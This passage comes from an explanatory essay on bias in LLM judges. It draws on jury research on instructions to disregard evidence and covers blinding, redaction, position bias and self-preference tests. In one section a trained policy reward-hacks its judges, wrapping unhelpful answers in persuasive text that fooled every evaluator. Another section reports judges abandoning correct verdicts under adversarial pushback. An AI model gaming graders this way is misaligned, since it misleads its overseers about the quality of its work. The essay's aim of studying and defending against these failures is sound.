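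Some rules that look sensible would probably fail such a test. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged debates about mystery stories and were invited to explain their verdicts. In a story about a diamond necklace, 29 of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence were right (85%), compared with 4 of the 16 who did not (25%). But in a story about a missing quarterback, 12 of the 19 who relied on physical evidence were right (63%), compared with 31 of the 41 who cited something else (76%). The groups are small and the judges chose whether to explain themselves, so the percentages are rough. Even so, a mediator who learned from the first story to favour physical evidence would have gained nothing by applying that rule to the second.

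### Telling people to disregard what they heard

When a jury hears something it should not have, the judge usually tells the jury to disregard it. Appeals courts generally presume that this works. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) tested that presumption by pooling 175 comparisons from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and the instruction did not eliminate the effect.

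Passages quoted in Temple Law School's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* describe the remaining effect as small but robust. When the evidence favoured the prosecution, instructions worked less well if they gave no reason for excluding it or said that the police had obtained it illegally. Jurors may not see an illegal search as a reason to doubt the evidence it produced. Temple Law School also mentions that people resist being told what to think about, and that instructions are often hard to understand.

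Telling jurors to disregard information can even backfire. In an experiment from the University of Chicago's jury project in the 1950s, mock juries awarded an average of $37,000 when they learned that the defendant had insurance, and $46,000 when the court also told them to disregard that fact. *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence* reports that jurors can also err in the other direction, sometimes trying so hard to ignore prejudicial evidence that they end up favouring the defendant.

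More elaborate instructions may work better than the standard instruction to disregard evidence. In *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?*, Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara (2024) tested four additions: making jurors suspicious of the evidence, giving them a substantive reason to ignore it, having them commit to ignoring it, and having them write advice for future jurors. The four worked best together. In a second experiment, using a hypothetical murder trial, mock jurors given all four convicted less often than those given only the standard instruction. However, the right target is the conviction rate among jurors who never heard the evidence, because a lower rate would reflect a different bias.

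Many courts assume that professional judges can disregard inadmissible information, even though jurors can't. Wistrich and colleagues tested this on federal and state judges with seven hypothetical cases. For each case, some judges read a version with an inadmissible item and others read one without it, and both groups decided the same question.

In one case, judges had to set pain and suffering damages for a schoolteacher who had lost an arm after a delivery truck hit him. Some judges also learned how much the teacher had demanded in failed settlement talks, and were reminded that such talks are inadmissible at trial. The awards, in thousands of dollars, were as follows:

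| What the judge knew | Judges | Mean award | Median award |
|---|---|---|---|
| No figure | 47 | 1,396 | 600 |
| Demand of $175,000 | 53 | 612 | 500 |
| No figure (second comparison) | 37 | 808 | 700 |
| Demand of $10 million | 38 | 2,210 | 1,000 |

The demands shifted the whole range of awards, so a few extreme awards do not explain the result. Among judges who saw the $10 million demand, the top quarter of awards began at $3 million, compared with $1 million in the matching group. The median moved less than the mean, falling by 17% with the low demand and rising by 43% with the high one. Both differences were statistically significant, including on a rank-based test, which gives little weight to extreme awards.

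The judges also failed to ignore a conversation protected by attorney–client privilege, the sexual history of an alleged rape victim, a plaintiff's criminal record, and information that prosecutors had promised not to use at sentencing. They did ignore a confession obtained in violation of the right to counsel, and the outcome of a search when deciding whether the police had good enough grounds for it. It isn't clear why. Perhaps judges apply the rules on confessions and searches so often that they have learned to set such facts aside.

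Some of these influences may not have made the rulings less accurate. Wistrich and colleagues acknowledge that a settlement demand gives some indication of how badly the plaintiff thinks he has suffered. Courts exclude it mainly so that people can negotiate openly. The researchers call this an extrinsic rule because it serves a policy other than accuracy. Intrinsic rules, such as Rule 403, exist to make verdicts more accurate.

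### Giving language models the same task

No published experiment seems to replicate the jury studies exactly by comparing the legal verdicts of models that never receive a piece of evidence with those of models that receive it and are told to disregard it. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses a suitable design, in which models estimate how likely an event was without knowing the outcome, after learning the outcome, and after learning it with an explicit instruction to ignore it.

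The closest evidence on grading comes from experiments with warnings to LLM judges, such as those tested by Kapetanovic and colleagues. The warnings partly worked in some experiments and failed in others. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found a pattern that resembles overcorrection in jurors. LLM judges checked whether documents were up to date using an incomplete record. When warned that the record might be wrong, three judges went back to the texts and caught problems they had been missing. But they also raised false alarms more often, about as often as when they had only the texts. They seem to have stopped using the record instead of weighing it against the texts, which would have worked better.

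Instructions to ignore something have also failed outside grading. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), models reported different levels of aversion to a task depending on how a tool was described. Telling them to treat that wording as cosmetic did not significantly change the effect in two of the four models, Gemini and Grok.

Studies of language models help explain this. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured how easily a concept could be recovered from a model's internal activity. A concept the model was told to suppress was somewhat harder to recover than one the prompt simply mentioned, but far easier than one that never appeared. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) found that telling a model not to mention something could make it more likely to do so. Neither study measured verdicts, and a model can represent a fact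 without using it. But they show that telling a model to ignore an item leaves it in a different state than deleting the item would.

Researchers have also put models in simulated trials, mostly to see whether they behave like people. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model's decision depended strongly on whether the lower court had followed precedent, but not on whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically. *Large language models (LLMs) as jurors* (2025) repeated a mock-jury experiment with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-o1. According to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, the models were more consistent than human jurors and less likely to convict, but they showed the same psychological biases. Both studies used models that are now old.

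Harrington and Stillwell (2026), in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*, asked hundreds of people to rate how incriminating various confessions were on a scale from 0 to 10, then prompted models to answer as jurors with the same demographic profiles. The human ratings differed from their own average by 2.03 points. GPT-4.1's average error was 2.52 points, Gemini 2.5's was 2.93 and Claude Sonnet 4's was 3.36. Claude rated the confessions 2.34 points too low on average, and Gemini rated them 0.81 too high. These errors matter to a lawyer who wants to predict a jury, but they don't show that the models judged the evidence badly, since nobody established how incriminating the confessions were.

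### What a developer can do that a court cannot

A model can judge the same case with and without a piece of information. The settlement experiment couldn't test judges this way, so it had to compare different people, who vary a lot. The two groups that saw no settlement figure read nearly identical cases, yet their mean awards were $1,396,000 and $808,000.

Comparing a model with itself removes most of this noise. Suppose an item lowers the rate of "pass" verdicts from 50% to 45%. A researcher comparing two groups of people would need about 1,560 in each to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level. If a model grades every case with and without the item, and the item turns 8% of verdicts from pass to fail and 3% from fail to pass, about 340 cases are enough.

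Once a juror has heard an inadmissible confession, the court can only tell her to disregard it or find a new jury. A developer can instead delete the confession and rerun the case on a model that has no memory of the first run, so telling the model to disregard it is mostly unnecessary. This doesn't hold for agents that keep notes between tasks.

Rerunning a model also avoids a problem that courts have in trials without a jury. The judge has to look at evidence to decide whether it is admissible, then disregard it if it isn't. One copy of a model can read everything and remove what breaks the rules, while another copy reads only what is left.

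Developers also have the advantage that retraining a model affects all of its later verdicts, whereas a court has to teach each new jury from scratch. But any new bias the retraining introduces will affect all of those verdicts too.

Courts have more control over background knowledge, because they can question potential jurors and dismiss anyone who has read too much about the case. A developer can't do this with a model whose training data include much of the internet. An AI judge may still remember an article after the author's name is removed, and it may recognise a well-known test question along with its published answer. The confessions used by Harrington and Stillwell came from US Supreme Court cases, which the models had probably read about and most of the human participants had not. A developer can test an AI judge on cases written after its training data end, but will need new cases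 once a later model has been trained on those.

### Twelve copies of one model

A jury is useful partly because its members make different mistakes, whereas copies of a model mostly make the same ones. At the correlations given earlier for repeated answers from one model, twelve copies are equivalent to 1.0 to 1.8 independent jurors. A vote among copies also lacks deliberation, in which one juror might point out something the others had missed. Letting the copies talk to each other would not necessarily help, because judges also react to their peers' opinions.

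Judges built on different companies' models can still have similar weaknesses. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models under several kinds of pressure and compared their patterns of weakness. Two Grok models had similar patterns, with a correlation of 0.89, but one of them also had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-5.2. The two Gemini models had the lowest correlation of any pair, at 0.32. A developer who wants varied judges therefore has to measure how they behave rather than rely on which company made them.

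A panel can be useful even when its majority verdict adds little. *Jagged Judges* found that the size of the initial majority among the nine models was the best available predictor of which verdicts would later change under pressure. Its correlation with the rate of change averaged 0.59 in absolute terms, compared with 0.42 for asking one model the same question repeatedly and 0.37 for swapping the order of two arguments. When a panel splits, a developer could send the case to a person.

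### Verdicts under pushback

Outsiders may not argue with jurors during deliberations, but they can argue with an LLM judge if the system it grades, or a person appealing its decision, can reply to the verdict. *Jagged Judges* tested how nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, respond to such arguments. The models gave verdicts on safety, toxicity, political answers and whether AI wrote a text. They then faced increasingly strong pushback over up to ten turns: mild doubt, a counterargument, an appeal to expert authority, a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed, and finally another model that adapted its arguments to the judge's replies.

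When the judges weren't challenged, trivial changes to the prompt altered only 2 to 9% of their verdicts, depending on the model. A single challenge, of one of four scripted types, altered 32% of GPT-5's verdicts and 26% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but only 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable model under trivial changes, at 2%, but the fourth most easily persuaded under sustained pressure, at 44%. Consistency under repetition is therefore poor evidence that a judge will keep its verdict when challenged.

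After ten turns with the adaptive persuader, about half of all verdicts had changed. The paper's headline range of 62 to 91% is higher, probably because it includes every verdict that at least one of three persuader models changed.

Most of the changes were for the worse, with 56 to 63% moving away from the correct answer under scripted pressure and 70% with the adaptive persuader. The paper concludes that the judges' tendency to give way outweighs any accurate reconsideration. However, these percentages are hard to interpret without the judges' starting accuracy. If a judge is right on 60% of cases and abandons right and wrong verdicts equally often, 60% of its changes will be for the worse. The results for scripted pressure could therefore mean that the judges gave way equally often whether they were right or wrong, which is still a problem, rather than more often when they were right.

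The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. On an ordinary sample from one of the safety datasets, the share of verdicts that scripted pressure changed was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, while the adaptive persuader was as effective as it was on the difficult cases. The researchers also didn't compare the judges with people, so nobody knows whether jurors would hold out longer. In most grading, a developer can avoid the problem by ending the conversation after the judge gives its verdict.

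### An advocate with a million trials

A policy in training can find a weakness in a trained judge that no lawyer would discover in a jury over a career, because the policy gets a score for every answer. A trial lawyer gets one verdict per trial and may never learn why the jury reached it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show how this can go wrong with judges that look accurate. They wanted to know whether judges that reason before scoring are safer to train against than judges that give a score immediately. The experiment had three stages:

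1. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, scored many answers from 0 to 9. The researchers treated its scores as the standard of correctness.
2. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores, some with reasoning and some without. The reasoning judges learned from the large model's own reasoning.
3. They trained policies to please one small judge at a time, then had the large model score the results.

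Policies trained against the non-reasoning judges soon earned nearly perfect scores from them, while their scores from the large model fell. Using bigger judges only delayed this. Policies trained against the reasoning judges earned high scores from the large model as well, so the training appeared to have worked.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that the most successful policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had stopped doing what users asked. In all of the more than 100 examples they inspected, it surrounded an unhelpful answer with text that led the judge to give it a high mark. They rewrote the large model's instructions to target this behaviour, but the model still failed to detect it.

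The trick also worked on another judge. On Arena-Hard, a public benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, the policy scored 89.6% for creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the hard prompts, but a second policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on them. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the result doesn't show that the trick would work on another company's judge. Policies built on two other base models scored much lower on the benchmark.

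The judges' accuracy before they were used to train policies did not predict how they would fail. One 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge, trained without access to the large model's reasoning, scored 85.99 on a 100-point measure of agreement with the large model. A 4-billion-parameter judge that had learned from that reasoning scored 85.94. Neither was safe to train against, because the first produced policies that only it rated highly and the second produced the policy that fooled all the evaluators.

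The policy needed large-scale training to find its trick. The large model's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then rose sharply, which suggests that the policy had found the trick by then. With at least 1,024 graded answers per step, this took at least 700,000 verdicts. A check after 500 steps would probably have found nothing alarming.

Lawyers may come a little closer to this position in future. Harrington and Stillwell describe companies that already sell simulated jurors for rehearsing a case, and *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) proposes simulated jurors for mock trials. A lawyer could try thousands of opening statements on them, but would learn the simulation's weaknesses, which real jurors may not share.

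### Would a good enough judge need exclusionary rules?

Legal scholars use the term "free proof" for a system in which the fact-finder may weigh any relevant evidence. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham argued for something close to it two centuries ago. On this view, only amateurs need exclusionary rules. American courts partly accept this when a judge sits without a jury. Wistrich and colleagues cite courts that apply the rules more loosely in such trials, and a standard handbook that claims judges' "professional experience in valuing evidence greatly lessens the need for exclusionary rules."

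The argument for free proof applies Good's theorem to courts, and it is sound if the fact-finder gives every item of evidence its proper weight. Experiments on professional judges cast doubt on whether experience teaches people to do this. The judges ignored two kinds of inadmissible information but failed to ignore five others, so their competence depended on the kind of information. A person's or model's general reputation for good judgment is therefore not enough to justify free proof.

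A developer can test whether a model judge should see each piece of information. Suppose the judge grades 400 cases with known answers, both with and without a log of test results, and the log corrects 24 wrong verdicts but makes 8 correct ones wrong. The judge is then four percentage points more accurate with the log and should see it. If seeing the author's name makes the same judge less accurate, as it might, the developer should withhold the name. The known answers must come from people or programs that did not see the information being tested, or the judge will score higher for sharing their bias.

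As with the claims of success discussed earlier, the result of this test goes out of date if the graded system can change the item in its own favor. Free proof is therefore more plausible for evaluating a finished model than for training one, provided that the model hasn't learned to get high scores from a similar judge. In training, it applies only to items that the model being trained can't reword, such as a log from the judge's own tools.

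Better judgment also doesn't remove the need for extrinsic rules. A perfectly rational court would still have reason to exclude settlement talks, because parties would stop speaking openly if their words could count against them. Developers who hide a model's chain of thought from its training grader similarly want the reasoning to stay informative, whether or not the grader could use it well.

Exclusion is harder when the biasing text is part of what the judge must grade. The policies trained by Liu and colleagues produced answers that contained persuasive text, so a judge couldn't grade the answers without reading it. To protect the judge, a developer would have had to first separate each answer from the commentary around it, as O'Keefe's mediator would.

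## How is biasing information removed before the evaluator reads it?

A program builds the judge's prompt from a record that may hold the task, the output, the author's name, the date, earlier scores and other information. Developers can do most of their blinding at this step with a few lines of code. Information carried by the output itself, such as a model's style, is harder to remove.

### Choosing what goes into the prompt

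The simplest method is an allow-list. The developer names the fields the judge needs, and the program copies only those into the prompt. A block-list, which names the fields to leave out, is less reliable because it lets through any field added later. If a colleague starts storing each answer's attempt number, the judge will see it until somebody notices and blocks it. An allow-list of the task, the answer and the marking guide would have kept out the attempt number and prior score that Kapetanovic and colleagues found to lower the scores judges gave.

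The list of what the judge sees can also be too short. It should include the source document whenever the judge has to check facts against it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compared judges that saw only an output with judges that also saw its source material. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. On one collection of claims, the worst judge with the source scored 0.775, while the best judge without it scored 0.587.

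Some irrelevant information does little harm. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) added irrelevant information to the prompts of safety judges, and most judges' performance hardly changed. Individual verdicts may still have changed and cancelled out, but the result suggests that developers should worry less about irrelevant information than about fields that hint at a verdict.

An allow-list doesn't filter the text inside the fields it lets through. An answer may include the name of the model that wrote it, and a test log may include a username in a file path. To redact such details, a program searches the text for names, institutions, dates and web addresses, replaces each with a neutral placeholder, and strips hidden metadata from attached files. It should use the same placeholder for every author, because "University A" and "Company B" would still reveal the type of institution.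 It also has to keep names that are part of the answer. If the question is who wrote *Hamlet*, the evaluator can't grade an answer with "Shakespeare" redacted. The search can miss indirect clues such as "as our earlier paper showed", and redaction doesn't remove the author's style.

### The order of candidates

A judge that compares two answers has to read one of them first. Randomising the order stops position from consistently favouring one system, though the judge can still see which answer came first. Over thousands of comparisons the bias largely averages out of the win rate, but position may still affect any single verdict. If single verdicts matter, the developer can run each comparison in both orders and keep only the verdicts that agree, which doubles the number of judge calls. In an experiment with 1,500 comparisons, swapping the answers changed 10.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's verdicts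 and 8.3% of GPT-5's (Singh, 2026, *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*).

The measured size of position bias depends on how the developer reads the judge's verdict. To save money, some developers look only at the judge's first token (a word or part of one) and take whichever of "A" and "B" is more probable there. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges did not begin with a verdict on 12 to 49% of pairs. Across all the judges they tested, this happened on 924 pairs. On those pairs, swapping the order of the answers flipped 89.7% of verdicts when the researchers forced a reading from the first token, but 47.5% when they let the judge finish writing. The shortcut changed accuracy by less than a point in most conditions, so it mainly misleads people measuring position bias.

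### A fresh context for each item

Developers often put many items in one prompt to save money, which lets each item affect the verdicts on the others. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had models grade the same 2,000 items in batches of 25, then again in different, shuffled batches. For five small models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, regrouping changed 11 to 22% of decisions about harmful comments and short exam answers. Trivial changes, such as rewording the instruction, also changed some decisions, but regrouping changed 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more. For four models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, regrouping changed somewhat fewer decisions, 6 to 15%.

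A developer who checked only overall quality would have missed this, because the batched scores ranked items almost as consistently with human labels as single-item scores did. Other items in the prompt shift a score slightly, which changes the decision only when the score is near the pass mark. In Xie and Alanwar's model, the share of changed decisions grows with the square root of the variance that the context adds to scores, so removing three quarters of that variance would only halve the number of changed decisions. Grading each batch in nine different orders and taking the majority verdict still left 52 to 60% of the changes, partly because reordering a batch does not change which items are in it.

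The alternative is to start a new conversation for every item. Xie and Alanwar recommend this for ambiguous items and point out that caching the shared instructions avoids most of the extra cost. A new conversation removes the influence of other items, as long as no memory or notes persist between conversations.

### Separate questions

Fresh contexts can also separate the parts of a single judgment. An early example is chain-of-verification, which researchers at Meta proposed in 2023 to reduce factual errors. A model drafts an answer, writes questions to check its claims, answers them and then revises the draft. If the draft is in context while the model answers the questions, the model may repeat the draft's mistakes. The factored version therefore answers each question in a new context without the draft. If the draft gives Marie Curie's birthplace as Kraków, the new context contains only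 the question "Where was Marie Curie born?" The model can then compare its answer, Warsaw, with the draft.

A judge can work through a marking guide in the same way, with one call for each criterion. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that judging all the criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. A small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, became more likely to mark criteria as met, by an amount that depended on the criterion's position in the list. The larger GPT-OSS-20B was less affected. Separate calls keep the verdict on one criterion from influencing the next, but the judge still reads the whole output each time, so a confident opening paragraph could raise its marks on every criterion.

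### Staged disclosure

Some information is both useful and biasing, so a developer may want the judge to see it eventually. Staged disclosure adapts the sequential unmasking used in forensic laboratories:

1. The judge reads the task and the output and gives a verdict.
2. A program saves the verdict where the judge can't change it.
3. The program reveals one more item, such as an earlier reviewer's note, and asks for a second verdict.
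4. The program saves the second verdict as well, and the developer applies a rule chosen in advance for which one counts.

The note can't influence the first verdict, but it can bias the second as much as it would without the stages. The judge may also stick to its first verdict, much as other judges followed an earlier score. Starting a new conversation for the second verdict avoids this. The two stages are then the same as running the model once without the note and once with it.

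Published tests of staged disclosure on AI judges are hard to find. Singh tested a related two-step procedure in which the judge loses information between steps and gains none. In the first call, the judge read both answers and recorded their strengths, errors and supporting evidence without naming a winner. In the second, it saw only that record and chose a winner. Singh compared this "evidence lock" with a single call in which the judge also had to list evidence but could still see the answers.

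| Judge and procedure | Agreement with human preferences | Verdicts changed by swapping the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, single call | 76.0% | 9.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, evidence lock | 71.7% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5, single call | 75.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5, evidence lock | 70.0% | 15.9% |

The lock also used more than twice as many tokens with Claude. A version that assessed the two answers in separate calls before comparing the records agreed with people even less often, at 67.3% for Claude and 69.2% for GPT-5. Singh acknowledges that the lock combines several changes, including an extra call and the loss of the original answers, so the experiment can't show which one lowered agreement. Most likely, the record left out details the second call needed. A developer who tries staged disclosure should therefore show the evaluator the output at every stage.

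### A screener without a vote

A second model could screen material for an AI judge, as the case manager does for a forensic examiner. It would read everything, including the author's name and the earlier scores, and mark what to remove, but it would not take part in the verdict. The judge would see only the rest. Unlike a redaction program, a model could recognise that "as our earlier paper showed" identifies an author.

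The screener could still influence the verdict through what it passes on. If it wrote a summary, it could make the work sound better or worse, and Singh's results suggest that a judge relying on the summary would be less accurate. A safer design would have the screener only list the passages to delete and an ordinary program delete them. Even then, a screener biased in the author's favor could delete evidence against the work, and an output could contain text designed to make the screener leave something in. Logging every deletion would let the developer check for both problems.

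Tests of non-voting screeners or staged disclosure for AI judges are hard to find. Both designs are plausible, but the case for them relies on forensic practice and on research into the biases they are meant to prevent.

### Removing the label from a judge's own work

Self-preference, an LLM judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, varies widely between models. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten judges' ratings of their own answers with the ratings other judges gave them. The results ranged from GPT-4o, which rated its own answers 38% lower than the other judges did, to GLM-4-flash, which rated its own 90% higher. Self-preference can also persist when judges use detailed marking guides. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a small Gemma model overestimated its own score on a set of medical conversations by nearly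 11 points. Gemma judges also tended to favour other Gemma models, while Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or other Llama models.

A judge could favour its own work because of a label or because it recognises the work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes with a task that involved no writing, so wording could not reveal which model had done the task. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

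Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores. But some models made better selections, which other judges also rated highly. After adjusting for this and for each judge's strictness, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.003 points, excluding two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. Including them raised the average to 0.18, although a different analysis that kept all ten and let self-preference vary between judges found no significant effect.

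The researchers then labelled selections as "your own selection" or "another language model", with half the labels false. Judges gave an average of 4.9 points to selections labelled as their own and 4.5 to those labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges favoured selections labelled as their own. On this task, removing the label would therefore remove a bias of about 0.4 points, and little bias would remain. But most graded outputs are written text, and a judge may recognise its own writing without a label.

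### Replacing two words

In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (AAAI proceedings, March 2026), Mahbub and Feng tried to make it harder for a judge model to recognise its own writing. Five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) answered 2,086 questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of roughly 4,200 words, and gave a short reason for each choice. Each model then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded verdicts that changed with the order.

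One study focused on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, so choosing its own answer was harmful self-preference. The three larger models were the more accurate judges overall, but their accuracy fell sharply in these cases. Judges that identified an answer as their own were more likely to prefer it (a correlation of 0.63 across the judges).

Next, a separate model replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. All five judges chose the correct answer more often afterwards. Mahbub and Feng show those results only in charts, but give figures for four more judges:

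| Judge | Correct verdicts when its own answer was wrong, before → after | Recognised its own answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

Accuracy rose by 3 to 7 points, but three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time. Mistral improved most even though it rarely recognised its own answers in the first place, which doesn't fit well with the idea that recognition drives the bias.

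Mahbub and Feng tested whether the synonyms had simply made the judge's answer worse. Judges' preferences changed much less when they compared altered answers from other models. Thirty human annotators made 2,500 comparisons between original and altered answers and saw no difference in quality.

The swaps also affected cases where the judge's own answer was correct. Overall, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three, including a drop of about 3% for DeepSeek-V3. In a similar experiment with code, another model rewrote the judge's programs in a different style without changing what they did. The judge Llama-3.3-70B then did better against five of six competing models and Llama-3.1-70B did better against three, while neither did worse against any.

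### Why the bias came back

Replacing two words helps, but paraphrasing the whole answer can make the bias worse. To remove differences in style, Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the competing answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own words. Harmful self-preference and self-recognition both rose.

Their explanation is that a judge can prefer an answer because it matches the judge's own, as well as for its style. A model that chose option B when answering the question will probably still favor B when judging, and this agreement decides the verdict once style no longer separates the two answers. To compare the two influences, the researchers paired each option with the other model's reasoning. The three larger judges became more likely to choose the correct option they had originally rejected when it came with their own reasoning, so style still affected their choices.

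A judge's agreement with its own answer explains why self-preference would survive the paraphrase, but doesn't fully explain why it increased. The judge might also write a less convincing paraphrase when it disagrees with an answer. The quality checks that Mahbub and Feng describe apply to the synonyms, so they don't rule this out. Having a third model paraphrase both answers would help test this.

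If shared belief is the cause, much of what looks like self-preference is ordinary error. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, using questions the judge had answered wrongly. They compared how strongly the judge preferred its own wrong answer to a correct one with how strongly it preferred another model's wrong answer to the same correct one, and counted only the excess as self-preference. Across 37,448 comparisons, the preference for other models' wrong answers accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference measured the usual way.

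They also applied this control to the QuALITY setup:

| Judge | Preference for its own wrong answers | Excess over other models' wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.0% | −6.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.5% | −7.6 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 35.3% | +6.5 points |

Only Llama 4 Scout favoured its own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers here, but larger gaps remained on other tests. On MMLU, a set of general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers by 19 points. The control doesn't contradict the effect of the synonyms, but it means that Mahbub and Feng's measure of harmful self-preference includes many mistakes unrelated to authorship.

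Rewriting the answers can't fix those mistakes, because a judge has to rely on its beliefs about what is correct. Mahbub and Feng accept that eliminating self-preference completely isn't plausible. They recommend not using a model to judge its own answers, which is simpler than disguising them. Gemma judges also favoured related models, so it would be sensible to choose a judge from another family, though it may still share the mistaken beliefs of the model that wrote the answers.

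### Testing whether isolation works

A developer who has withheld a field should check that it no longer affects the score. The developer can first change the field in the stored record, rebuild the prompt and compare the two prompts. If they are identical, the field can't reach the judge through the prompt, and the developer doesn't need to run any scoring.

If the prompts differ, or if the judge has tools or a memory that might expose the field, the developer has to measure its effect:

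1. Choose a fixed set of outputs and score each one.
2. Score them again with nothing changed, and count how many verdicts flip. This is the ordinary variation between runs.
3. Change only the field, score the outputs once more and count the flips from the first run.
4. Compare the two counts.

The new value should be about as long as the old one, since adding text can itself affect a judge. The developer should change one field at a time, or it will be unclear which one mattered. Counting the replies with no usable verdict also helps, since the field may affect how often they occur.

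Suppose a developer runs a pass/fail judge twice on the same 400 outputs, and it changes its verdict on 24 of them (6%). If it changes its verdict on 52 (13%) when the author's name is changed, chance is an unlikely explanation for the increase. If it changes its verdict on 34 (8.5%), the extra 2.5 points could be chance, but the name could also be raising the rate by as much as 6 points.

To see in advance how small an effect the test can detect, let q be the ordinary flip rate, δ the extra flip rate the field causes and n the number of outputs. The standard error of the difference between the two flip rates is at most about √[(2q + δ)/n]. At the usual 5% significance level, a test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 standard errors in size, so the smallest detectable effect solves

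δ = 2.8 × √[(2q + δ)/n].

With q = 0.06 and n = 400, δ is 0.059, or 5.9 percentage points. If the developer expects the field to push verdicts in one direction, comparing pass rates is more sensitive and needs only two runs. For that comparison, q replaces 2q in the equation.

| Outputs | Smallest detectable rise in flips | Smallest detectable one-way shift in pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.4 points | 11.8 points |
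| 400 | 5.9 points | 4.5 points |
| 1,600 | 2.7 points | 2.0 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 points | 0.7 points |

Comparing pass rates won't reveal a field's effect if the field raises some verdicts and lowers as many others, so both tests are worth running. A hundred outputs will reveal only large effects, which may be enough for a rough evaluation. But training can amplify a bias of one or two points, and detecting a bias that small takes thousands of outputs.

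Scoring the same few outputs many times is a poor substitute for scoring more outputs. Kapetanovic and colleagues requested 8,000 scores from each model under each condition, but for only 20 texts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores dropped by an average of 0.71 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.25 to 1.14, because the effect varied so much between texts. Narrowing that interval would have required more texts, since more repeats would barely have changed it.

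Changing a field doesn't alter the output, so it can't reveal whether the output's style leaks biasing information. To find such leaks, the developer has to alter the style and check that the quality hasn't changed, as Mahbub and Feng did by replacing words with synonyms.

### Finding biases nobody listed

All these methods require the developer to know what to remove or test. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, describe a way to search for biases automatically. A stronger "teacher" model looks for weaknesses in a judge, starting from a list of seven known biases:

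1. The teacher takes pairs of answers and rewrites the worse answer in each to exploit a known bias, for example by making it longer, while trying to keep it wrong.
2. The judge compares the answers and explains its choices.
3. When the judge picks the worse answer, it has to explain its reasoning further.
4. The teacher reads these explanations, proposes new biases that might lie behind the errors and merges duplicates.
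5. The teacher rewrites the worse answers in a separate test set to exploit each proposed bias. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list.
6. The process repeats for up to four rounds.

The biases it found included a preference for new or unusual information and a preference for answers that match the source text word for word, even when other answers are just as good. Across seven small judges, the lists grew by 14 (Qwen3-8B) to 48 biases (Qwen2.5-1.5B). Exploiting these biases on the test set raised error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%.

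The number of biases is probably too high, because a proposed bias is listed if it raises the error rate at all. Rewriting answers will change some verdicts whether or not the bias is real, and about half of these random changes would raise the error rate. This matters most for judges that are close to guessing, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had the longest list and an error rate of 48.6% before any rewriting. Lai and colleagues also measured the average rise on the same test set they used to select the biases, which exaggerates the rise. They could correct both problems by requiring a rise larger than chance would explain and confirming it on new pairs.

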